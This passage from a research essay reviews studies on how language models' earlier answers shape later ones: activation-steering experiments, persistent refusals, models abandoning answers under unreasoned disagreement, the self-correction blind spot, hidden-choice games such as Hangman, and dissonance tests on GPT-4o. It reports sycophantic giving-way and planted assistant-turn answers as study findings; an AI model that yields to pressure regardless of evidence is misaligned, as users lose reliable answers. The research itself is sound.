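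Removing the direction left no more than 17% of the coupling in any model, even when Armstrong looked separately at confident and unconfident answers. Removing a random direction left 75% to 106% of it. The direction was also much the same across topics, so saying Yes about tomatoes or politicians evidently affects the model in nearly the same way as saying Yes about chess. Armstrong took an average from three kinds of subject and tested it on the fourth. In nearly every model, that average accounted for most of what a single edit could transfer.

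The direction may represent little more than the word Yes as opposed to No. Removing it changed some answers even when questions were asked on their own. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their answers to these questions, but Qwen3-4B kept 66% and Qwen3-1.7B only 60%. Armstrong accepts that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no. Some of the coupling may therefore have disappeared because removing the direction interfered with the second answer directly. That can't explain the whole reduction, because removing the direction only at the first answer, in a single layer, also reduced the coupling, leaving 16% to 88% of it in the instruction-tuned models.

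The edit did little other damage as long as it skipped the first token of the conversation. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token regardless of its content. When Armstrong edited it along with the rest, Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 15 times its normal value. When the edit skipped the first token, perplexity rose by 10% in Gemma-2-27B and by no more than 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-tuned models.

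Armstrong also looked for the heads that do the reading, by copying the output of selected heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. In the base models and the three smallest instruction-tuned ones, copying ten heads reproduced all of the coupling. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, ten heads reproduced 41% to 79% of it, and in the two largest models 28% and 40%. Ten heads picked at random never reproduced more than 10%. Finding a short list of responsible heads in a small model therefore doesn't mean the list will be similarly short in a large one.

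Pressure from outside the model may work through fewer attention heads. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a passage arguing for a wrong option. One or a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the passage's effect. These heads copied whichever option they attended to, and the passage redirected their attention. But copying one of four listed options is simpler than using an earlier answer to respond to a new question, so the task may explain the difference in the number of heads.

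### When a Yes makes the next Yes less likely

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, coupling was positive in fewer than half of the pairs. The figure was 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16% for Qwen2.5-14B. If models simply tended to agree with their own earlier answers, coupling would be positive in almost every pair.

Some of these negative couplings are sensible. Someone who has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby, and someone who has called a tomato a fruit may not want to call it a vegetable too. A more sophisticated tendency toward consistency would fit each answer to the meaning of the previous one, so the sign of the coupling would depend on the pair of questions.

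That version also fails for at least some models. Five of the six questions about social groups ask about good qualities, such as whether most politicians are honest, trustworthy or competent. Someone who has just called politicians honest should be more likely to call them trustworthy. Such pairs make up about 17% of the total. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B, coupling was positive in only 12% of all pairs, so some pairs of good qualities must not have shown the expected positive coupling.

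The sign of the coupling depends mostly on the second question. Armstrong pushed the residual stream a fixed distance along the shared direction, toward Yes, which raised the odds of answering Yes to some questions and lowered them for others. How a question responded to this push predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models tested, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.95, while the strength of the mark left by the first answer predicted very little. This also limits what the similarity of two arrows can explain, because the similarity is the same whichever question comes first, but the coupling can change with the order.

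*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) treats steering of this kind and examples in the context as two ways of changing the same belief. An earlier answer would then be one more piece of evidence, as in the continuation account.

Instruction tuning made negative responses more common in every case where Armstrong could compare a base model with its tuned version.

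| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions where a push toward Yes lowers the odds of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, tuned | 12% | 96% |

Earlier answers also moved later ones in the base models, mostly in the same direction, though nobody had trained these models to be an assistant with a reputation for consistency. Removing the shared direction got rid of most of the effect in them too. So learning to predict text is enough to produce coupling, and instruction tuning mainly changes which way it goes. Tuning didn't reliably make the effect bigger. The average change in probability fell in Mistral-7B, rose in Qwen3-4B and stayed the same in Qwen2.5-7B. However, three base models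 are a small sample, and their training text can include conversations with chatbots.

The system prompt can matter as much as training. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads responsible for the effect under the survey prompt now had the opposite effect. Keeping the survey prompt but asking for True or False instead of Yes or No raised the share only to 18%, so the increase came from the role rather than the answer words. In the five other models Armstrong tested this way, switching roles changed the share by less than 20 percentage points.

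I find it hard to reconcile this reversal with a general tendency toward consistency, because whether politicians can be honest but untrustworthy doesn't depend on who is answering.

 

The couplings were overwhelmingly negative, which is evidence against such a drive even though the survey prompt asks the model to imitate a random adult and people's opinions are often incoherent. Incoherent opinions would give couplings scattered around zero. The continuation account is compatible with either sign, because the system prompt is part of the text being continued, but it didn't predict that the couplings would be negative.

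Evidence from larger commercial models is harder to interpret. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, after a history of verdicts that were 90% Yes or 90% No. Temkit reports that models drifted toward the prevailing verdict, more strongly after No. However, the paper's formula implies that models said Yes about 5 percentage points more often after a mostly Yes history but No about 11 points less often after a mostly No history, which is the opposite of the reported drift.

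In GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, both kinds of history raised the token probability of Yes, which supports the formula. If that reading is right, a history of verdicts made the models more lenient whatever the verdicts were. Coupling would not show this shift, because it subtracts the effect of one history from the effect of the other, and anything they share cancels out.

### How far the result reaches

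Armstrong prefilled every first answer, and answers the models chose themselves might affect later ones differently. All the questions were binary and most were matters of opinion, so the results may differ for graded or longer answers. Armstrong also switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models that offer it, and Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning eliminated self-conditioning in that family. The largest models, which had about 72 billion parameters and ran only in compressed form, were well short of the leading commercial systems.

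A more basic gap is that the first answer always appeared in the assistant's turn. The same Yes from the user, or from another person quoted in the conversation, might have left the same mark inside the model and had the same effect. The experiment didn't test this, so it shows that an earlier answer steers a later one, but not that it matters who gave the earlier answer.

### Refusals that follow refusals

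Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whole conversations instead of pairs of answers. Their framework, History Echoes, covers three kinds of behaviour: factual errors, refusals and sycophancy. They ran three open models through conversations in which each question resembled the one before, and recorded whether the behaviour occurred in each turn. They then added two probabilities: the chance that a turn with the behaviour is followed by another with it, and the chance that a turn without the behaviour is followed by another without it. If the previous turn makes no difference, the sum is 1.

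The average was 1.31. Refusals persisted most. On one set of harmful requests, 89% of refusals were followed by another refusal and 70% of compliant answers by another compliant answer, for a sum of 1.59. Factual errors persisted least, at about 1.12.

Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between the model's average internal state when a behaviour was present and when it was absent. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Behaviours with wider angles persisted more (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its state usually turned through less than the full angle, as if part of the old state remained. The conference summary of *Old Habits Die Hard* calls this a "geometric trap" that confines the model's state to one region.

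Much of the persistence may come from grouping similar questions, just as a model can make several false claims in a row when the topic is obscure. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average sum fell to 1.06, as expected if grouping contributes to the persistence. The angles hardly changed, so a wide angle alone doesn't keep a model in the same state.

They also ran a better test on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. Adding up their figures gives 1.03 to 1.20, so the previous turn still has some influence, but it looks considerably smaller than the headline number. They acknowledge that their work doesn't establish causation.

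In both studies, earlier answers affect later ones, and the geometry of a model's internal states helps predict how much. Armstrong's evidence is stronger because it comes from changing one token and from editing the model directly. It also suggests that earlier answers don't trap the model in one region of its internal states. A model computes a new state for every token rather than keeping one between turns, and attention heads bring in information from the old states, which can push the next answer either way. A trap might explain why refusals follow refusals, but not why a Yes more often made the next Yes less likely in most of Armstrong's instruction-tuned models.

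## Commitment: what it would take, and what the tests show

Armstrong's term "commitment direction" is odd, since a first Yes often made the next Yes less likely. But "commitment" has several meanings, and a model could fit only some of them.

### Four senses of the word

In the loosest sense, speakers are committed to an answer if they keep giving it, even without a firm preference for it. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models number sequences with more than one reasonable continuation, much as 1, 2, 4 could continue with 7 or 8. The models' average consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, but they usually assigned substantial probability to other answers too.

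In *The Psychology of Commitment* (1971), the social psychologist Charles Kiesler used "commitment" to mean what binds people to their own past acts. The bond is stronger if they acted freely and in public and can't undo what they did. Someone who signs a petition in front of the neighbours may defend the cause more firmly afterwards, and cognitive dissonance is one proposed reason. A stranger's signature would not affect them in the same way as their own.

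Philosophers of dialogue use "commitment" to mean a position a speaker has publicly taken. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin gave each speaker in an argument a "commitment store", a list of the statements they have made or accepted and not yet withdrawn, whether or not they believe them. *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, sets out rules for withdrawing statements. Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that anyone who asserts something takes on a duty to give reasons for it when challenged. Speakers who are committed in this sense can still change their answer, but they have to do so openly.

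Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes a decision as settling a question before the person acts. The decision resists reconsideration but doesn't rule it out. Someone who decides to take the morning train, for example, stops comparing trains and books a taxi to fit that plan. They will reconsider if the line closes, but not every time a friend mentions the bus.

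Experiments can distinguish these senses of commitment. If a model is bound by its own acts, it should defer much less to an earlier answer when it reads that someone else gave it. If it is maintaining a public standing, it should defend an answer only as far as the reasons support it, and admit when it changes the answer. An intention must exist before the words that report it. These tests can't detect feelings, so a model could behave as Kiesler's theory predicts without feeling bound.

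### An adviser that did not exist

The most detailed evidence on persistence comes from Kumaran and colleagues, whose full experiment added advice to the latitude questions. The second message described another language model trained on the same data and gave its accuracy on such questions. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out. The researchers invented the adviser and set its accuracy between 50% and 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. The first answer was either visible or hidden, which made 36 versions in total, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

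Averaged over all versions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Gemma never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% of the time with it visible.

Seeing its earlier answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 21 percentage points. The increase was unjustified, because Gemma's confidence already matched its accuracy almost perfectly when the answer was hidden and it received no advice. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, which in people means being more confident in an option, and less willing to abandon it, because they chose it. A larger Gemma model, GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers less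 often when they could see them.

A model could produce these results by copying its first answer without rereading the question. To check, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question. To test whether the model simply trusts what it reads over what it learned in training, they also invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the context. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden, a bias about as large as before.

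These controls rule out blind copying but not the continuation account. A speaker's opinion can't raise the confidence of a model that is already certain which number is even, but it can when the model is 75% sure of a latitude. If the model treats its own answer as coming from a speaker who is right nine times in ten, its confidence rises 21 points, from 75% to 96%. The exact match is partly luck, because nine in ten was an arbitrary choice and Gemma's confidence varied between questions. But an increase of this size doesn't require the model to favor an answer because it is its own.

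### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Kumaran and colleagues' best evidence for commitment comes from a test in which they told Gemma, in the second message, that another model had given the first answer. Gemma then changed that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, so the bias disappeared. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and not from anchoring on whatever answer came first.

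However, the researchers changed more than the label. The new message also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, a warning the main experiment didn't give about Gemma's own answer. The warning appeared just before the adviser's stated accuracy, which made the adviser look like the better source. An impartial reader would give little weight to an answer of unknown accuracy, so the warning alone might have removed the bias.

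Separating the effect of the attribution from that of the warning would take four versions, with the answer attributed to Gemma or to another model, and with or without the warning. Until someone runs them, this control is weak evidence for Kiesler's sense of commitment, especially as experiments on models reviewing their own work suggest that authorship labels alone do little. The control does show that information about an earlier answer can lead a model to discount it. The published changes are all in the user's message, so the answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn.

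A model may also be able to detect that an answer isn't its own. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal states and tell them apart from text they have read. In one experiment, described in a summary of the same title on the forum LessWrong, the researchers prefilled a reply with the out-of-place word "bread", and in the next turn Claude disowned it as an accident. When they also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

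This doesn't require memory beyond the conversation. The text before a reply produces internal states that partly determine what the model writes next, and later tokens can draw on those states. The model may therefore defer less to a planted answer that clashes with them than to one it wrote itself, though a plausible wrong latitude is much harder to detect than "bread".

### The same mistake in the user's turn

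Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error, with the same wording, in either the assistant's turn or the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." When the error was in the assistant's turn and the model continued from there, it ended its reply without a correction. When the error was in the user's message, the model replied that the answer is 2.

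Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but after only 20% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from slips in simple sums to flawed solutions to competition-style maths problems. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct many of the same errors in the user's message.

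In one condition, the model is partway through a reply, and in the other it is starting a new reply to somebody else. That difference could explain the result, even though the result looks like a speaker refusing to take back their own words. People often correct mistakes in messages they receive, but written text seldom shows an author stopping to correct the previous sentence. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and makes no claim about authorship.

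Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off, average accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. "Wait" contains no information about whether the answer is 2 or 3, but it makes a correction the natural continuation, so the result favours the continuation account over a commitment to past statements. Because all the test items contained errors, the experiment doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

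Tsui argues that the blind spot comes from a lack of corrections in the text that developers use to train chat models. As evidence, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in public training datasets. In five standard collections of example conversations, the median response contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models themselves had a small blind spot or none, and in a few cases did slightly better with errors in their own turn.

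Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of the reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, but the model still improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of checking. This training result is better evidence than the word counts. However, reasoning examples also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as working through a problem before answering, so the corrections may not explain all of the improvement.

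The speaker's role does seem to matter inside the model. Much as Armstrong did for Yes and No, Tsui computed an average direction, from the model's internal state after an error in its own turn to its state after the same error in the user's turn. Pushing two small models along this direction generally made them correct more errors in their own turn, while random pushes of the same size mostly didn't. "Wait" barely moved the models along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

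The figure of 64.5% also comes entirely from planted errors. When researchers took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to catch the rest, since a model that gets a fact wrong often doesn't know the right one. Models treat text in their own turn differently, as Kiesler's sense of commitment requires, but training text with few corrections would produce the same difference without any bond to their earlier answers.

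### Giving way to reasons

A committed speaker should give up an answer for a good reason and keep it when the reason is poor. Kumaran and colleagues could measure this because they had told the model how accurate its adviser was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the right response. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

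(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56,

so it should keep its answer, though only just.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In this example, its confidence would fall from 75% to about 27%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with it moved its confidence by nearly the right amount (1.095 times as far as it should have). Gemma therefore overreacted to disagreement specifically, rather than to advice in general.

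The formula also implies that the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. Gemma switched far more readily than this rule allows.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below (Bayes' rule) | Gemma switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than a coin, so its disagreement should have counted for nothing.

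When Gemma could see its first answer, contrary advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, after allowing for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. The boost and the overreaction to advice are errors in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. With its answer visible and contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B ended up 9 points too confident. The larger Gemma 3 27B was less than 1 point too confident on average, but only because its two errors nearly cancelled out.

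In GPT-4o, the errors didn't cancel. With no advice, it changed a visible answer 0.7% of the time and a hidden one 35.2% of the time, which looks like strong commitment. But when the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones, so seeing its answer made little difference. People who are bound by a public act or have a settled plan don't usually give way so easily.

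In ordinary conversations, people often object without giving a reason. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models that their answers were incorrect and measured whether the models kept confident answers more often than doubtful ones (*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*). A score of +1 means that a model was always more likely to keep answers it was more confident in, and −1 means the reverse. When confidence was measured from the models' output probabilities, average scores ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini, scored 0.44.

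These scores depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when they used its output probabilities and +0.64 when they used how often it repeated an answer over many attempts. The score also doesn't measure how often a model gives in overall, so a model could score well while abandoning most of its correct answers. But all the models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, which suggests that their resistance is related to something relevant to correctness.

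Pal and colleagues also found that models handle evidence badly even when nobody objects to their answers. They gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for a judgement about diabetes, then supplied the rest and asked again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first. Some of what looks like stubbornness or weakness under criticism may therefore just be error in calculating probabilities.

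If nobody offers a reason, a model's confidence in its answer should not change. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise as the models reread their own answers. It fell by 3.2 points in Claude and rose by 0.7 in GPT-5.2 and 0.1 in Gemini. Only Claude's change was statistically significant. Almost all of Claude's fall came from open-ended questions, where its confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, the models started out nearly certain, so their confidence had little room to rise.

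The study is too small to settle much. It used 15 questions per model in these conversations, only five of them open-ended. Harshavardhan also writes that the study measured confidence with a follow-up used once in each conversation, so it is unclear how it could compare confidence at the first and fifth turns.

The control condition raises a bigger doubt. Harshavardhan asked the same questions in five separate sessions, and Gemini's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.327 in the first session to 0.005 in the second. The sessions shared no text, so the first could not have helped Gemini in the second. A change in scoring is therefore a likelier explanation than Harshavardhan's, which is that Gemini improves naturally unless it sees its earlier answers. A third of the questions were open-ended, with no single right answer, and marking all the confident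 answers to them wrong would by itself give an error of about a third.

The tests don't clearly show that newer models grow surer of an answer by elaborating on it. This doesn't contradict the 21-point rise in Gemma 3 12B, since Harshavardhan didn't compare a visible answer with a hidden one.

### Changing an answer openly

Commitment as a public standing is the hardest sense to judge, because it depends on what a model writes when it changes an answer. Kumaran and colleagues allowed only replies of the form "My final answer is: a", so a model could not acknowledge a change. Tsui came closer to measuring this by counting words such as "Wait" and "However". On primary-school maths problems, models used 179.5% more of these words after an error in the user's message than after the same error in their own turn. On harder problems, they used 73.6% more. So models signal disagreement with others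 far more readily than retractions of their own answers, at least within a single reply.

An admission also has to change what the speaker says afterwards. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that admits its mistake and then repeats it. A speaker who followed Hamblin's rules would have removed cheeseburgers from the list permanently.

On the other hand, some behaviour fits the public sense of commitment better than Kiesler's. GPT-5.2's apology for the planted "garbage text" is hard to explain as loyalty to a past act, because the model didn't write it. The apology is easier to explain if speakers must defend or withdraw anything listed under their name, as with Hamblin's list, regardless of what they privately remember or believe. The transcript is already such a list. Users can hold a model to what it wrote, and that part of the public sense doesn't depend on anything inside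 the model.

A direct test would be to let models reply freely, collect cases where an answer changed, and count how many replies mention the change. It should also include checking whether the old answer comes back later.

### Twenty questions

Commitment in Bratman's sense requires something that exists before the words do. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to argue that a chat model usually has no such thing. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model will agree to think of an object too, but according to the paper it doesn't pick one. It gives answers that fit the earlier ones, and many objects remain possible until it has to name one.

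Rerunning a reply gives evidence that the model had not settled on an object. Suppose the player gives up and the model names a teapot as the object. If the player reruns that reply, the model may instead name a candle, which fits all its earlier answers equally well. A person who had been thinking of a teapot would name it both times. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the players never agree on an object and their answers narrow down what it could be.

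Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. In each conversation, they asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was one particular number. They tested 17 models this way, 200 times for each number. If a model picks one number each time and answers honestly, its rates of Yes across the ten numbers must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, they added up to less than 0.05. These models almost always answered No, perhaps because any single guess is probably wrong.

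Three models came within 0.2 of the correct total, but for one of them, a version of GPT-4o, this was a coincidence. Its total was 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. Its Yes answers were mostly to 7, the number people also tend to pick.

In a longer game, the same researchers asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. In 86.5% of games, GPT-4o eventually gave answers that no object on the list could satisfy. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o not having privately chosen an object, but their control weakens this explanation. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they told it at every step which object it had and how all the objects ranked. Most of the contradictions must have come from making the comparisons or from keeping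 track of a very long conversation.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. The model chose a secret word and a program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. To pass, the model had to say Yes to the word it revealed and No to the other four candidates. Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they could read only the visible conversation. Software that stores and retrieves parts of the conversation didn't help, because the secret had never appeared there.

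Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that such a model can't succeed. Suppose the visible game fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret, but the model's input is the same either way, so it is equally likely to say Yes in both cases and can't be right in both.

The proof is sound for a secret that could have been either word, but the theorem is stated slightly too broadly. A model that always chose "jazz" after the same opening would never contradict itself, and the player wouldn't know. But a model that has only the visible text can't make a fresh choice among several words and then keep to it.

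Shanahan and colleagues had noted that this is easy to avoid by letting the model write down its object where the user can't see it. This works well in Hangman. When the models could reread their private reasoning from earlier turns, they passed in 82% to 98% of games. With a short private note, rewritten each turn, they passed in 76% to 100%. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, the pass rate with private reasoning was only 16% to 82%, partly because one model kept revealing the illness.

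So whether a model can hold a choice from one turn to the next depends largely on whether its software keeps its earlier reasoning or private notes.

Within a single reply, a model's preference for an answer can settle shortly before the answer appears. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B work through simple arithmetic questions and end with a Yes or No verdict. At each token before the verdict, they compared the probabilities of Yes and No. On average, the preference settled on the eventual answer 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared, including when that answer was wrong. The working may already have made the answer obvious by then, and the lead was shorter in a version with stricter formatting. Altering the model's internal state also shifted the preference without reliably changing the answer, so the early preference isn't quite a decision.

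A stored choice is only part of an intention in Bratman's sense, because an intention also has to resist reconsideration. The Hangman games didn't test this, since nobody gave the model a reason to change its word. A fuller test would let a model record a plan privately, then offer it weak and strong reasons to drop the plan. The results would be compared with those of a model that reads the same plan in someone else's notes.

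## Cognitive dissonance and the essay experiments

People may stand by something they did because going back on it would be uncomfortable. The social psychologist Leon Festinger built a theory on that discomfort in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). The theory predicts when people's opinions will change to match their actions, and psychologists have since tried its best-known kind of experiment on GPT-4o.

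### When opinions follow actions

Festinger used "cognition" to mean anything people know or believe, including about their own behaviour. Two cognitions, considered by themselves, are dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other. For example, knowing that one smokes is dissonant with knowing that smoking is dangerous, because the danger is a reason not to smoke.

According to Festinger, dissonance is unpleasant and drives people to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat. Smokers can quit, stop believing the medical research, or look for information that makes smoking seem less harmful. People tend to change whatever is easiest to change. They can't unsay a public statement, so they often change their private opinion instead.

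Good reasons for an act make it less dissonant. If *D* is the total weight of the cognitions that conflict with the act and *C* is the total weight of those that support it, the amount of dissonance depends on

*D* / (*D* + *C*).

Festinger imagined a man who dislikes comic books and accepts a million dollars to say in public that he likes them. If his dislike has a weight of 1 and the money has a weight of 99, the dissonance ratio is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, and he can go on disliking comics with little discomfort. If he says it as a small favour with a weight of 1, the ratio is 0.5. Nobody knows how to measure these weights, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect.

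Dissonance theory predicts that a small reward will change people's opinions more than a large one, provided it is enough to get them to act against those opinions. Later researchers usually varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid, since being ordered to do something also justifies doing it. In their version, people change an opinion when they have acted against it, have too little outside justification for doing so, and feel that they could have refused.

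### A dollar for a lie

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested the prediction about rewards on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then another half hour giving pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then told some of them that an assistant had failed to turn up, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really working for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know about the payment asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting).

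Students who had not told the lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who told it for $20 gave −0.05, and those who told it for $1 gave +1.35. Festinger's theory predicts this pattern. If larger rewards made people more enthusiastic, the $20 group would be expected to give a higher rating than the $1 group.

The students paid $1 didn't talk themselves into the lie by putting more effort into telling it. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and they asked two people who didn't know the payments to rate them. The students paid $20 scored slightly higher on every measure, including how convincing they were. Daryl Bem later argued, however, that people could infer their opinions from their behaviour without feeling any discomfort.

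The experiment was small, with 20 students per group in the final analysis. The researchers also left out 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group, who suspected the real purpose, refused the job or told the other participant the truth. Students who won't lie for a dollar may be the hardest to persuade that the tasks were fun, so leaving them out could have exaggerated the effect.

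In induced compliance experiments, researchers lead people to argue against their own view on an issue and then ask them what they think about it.

### Thirty-nine laboratories and a tuition rise

Most later studies of induced compliance asked people to write a short essay. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this version with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which found a very large effect of choice with only ten people per group.

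At most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large tuition increase. One group wrote arguments for the increase after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A second group wrote the same kind of arguments, but the experimenter simply told them to begin. A third group was free to refuse and wrote about other policies.

| Average | For the increase, free to refuse | For the increase, told to write | Other policies, free to refuse |
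|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it didn't affect their opinions. Arguing for the increase made them slightly more favourable to it. The effect of choice on opinions, measured as Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores), was −0.03. The effect of arguing for the increase instead of writing about other policies was 0.26, which is small.

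The students who argued for the increase also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted supported the increase less afterwards, and adjusting for these feelings widened the gap between the groups. If discomfort had caused the change of opinion, adjusting for it should have narrowed the gap. This isn't decisive, because students who strongly opposed the increase would probably feel more conflicted and be harder to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

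Critics of the replication noticed that students in the low-choice group, who were told to write the essay, still felt moderately free, rating their freedom near the middle of the scale on average. If they felt free enough to experience dissonance, both groups would have changed their opinions. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept this possibility, but they found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group felt even freer and the researchers still interpreted their results as support for the theory. Most of the earlier studies they list had fewer than 25 people per condition, so their estimates were imprecise.

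Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the increase, those who felt freer supported it more. Sleegers and colleagues reply that students with strong opinions may have both felt less free to write against them and been less likely to change them.

On the best available evidence, people's views shift slightly toward a position they have argued for, and giving them a choice about whether to argue it makes little or no difference. The replication therefore changes what counts as humanlike behavior in a language model, but it doesn't refute Festinger's theory, which other kinds of experiment also test.

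### GPT-4o on Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o an induced-compliance task. In their first experiment, it wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose which side to argue, but that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other.

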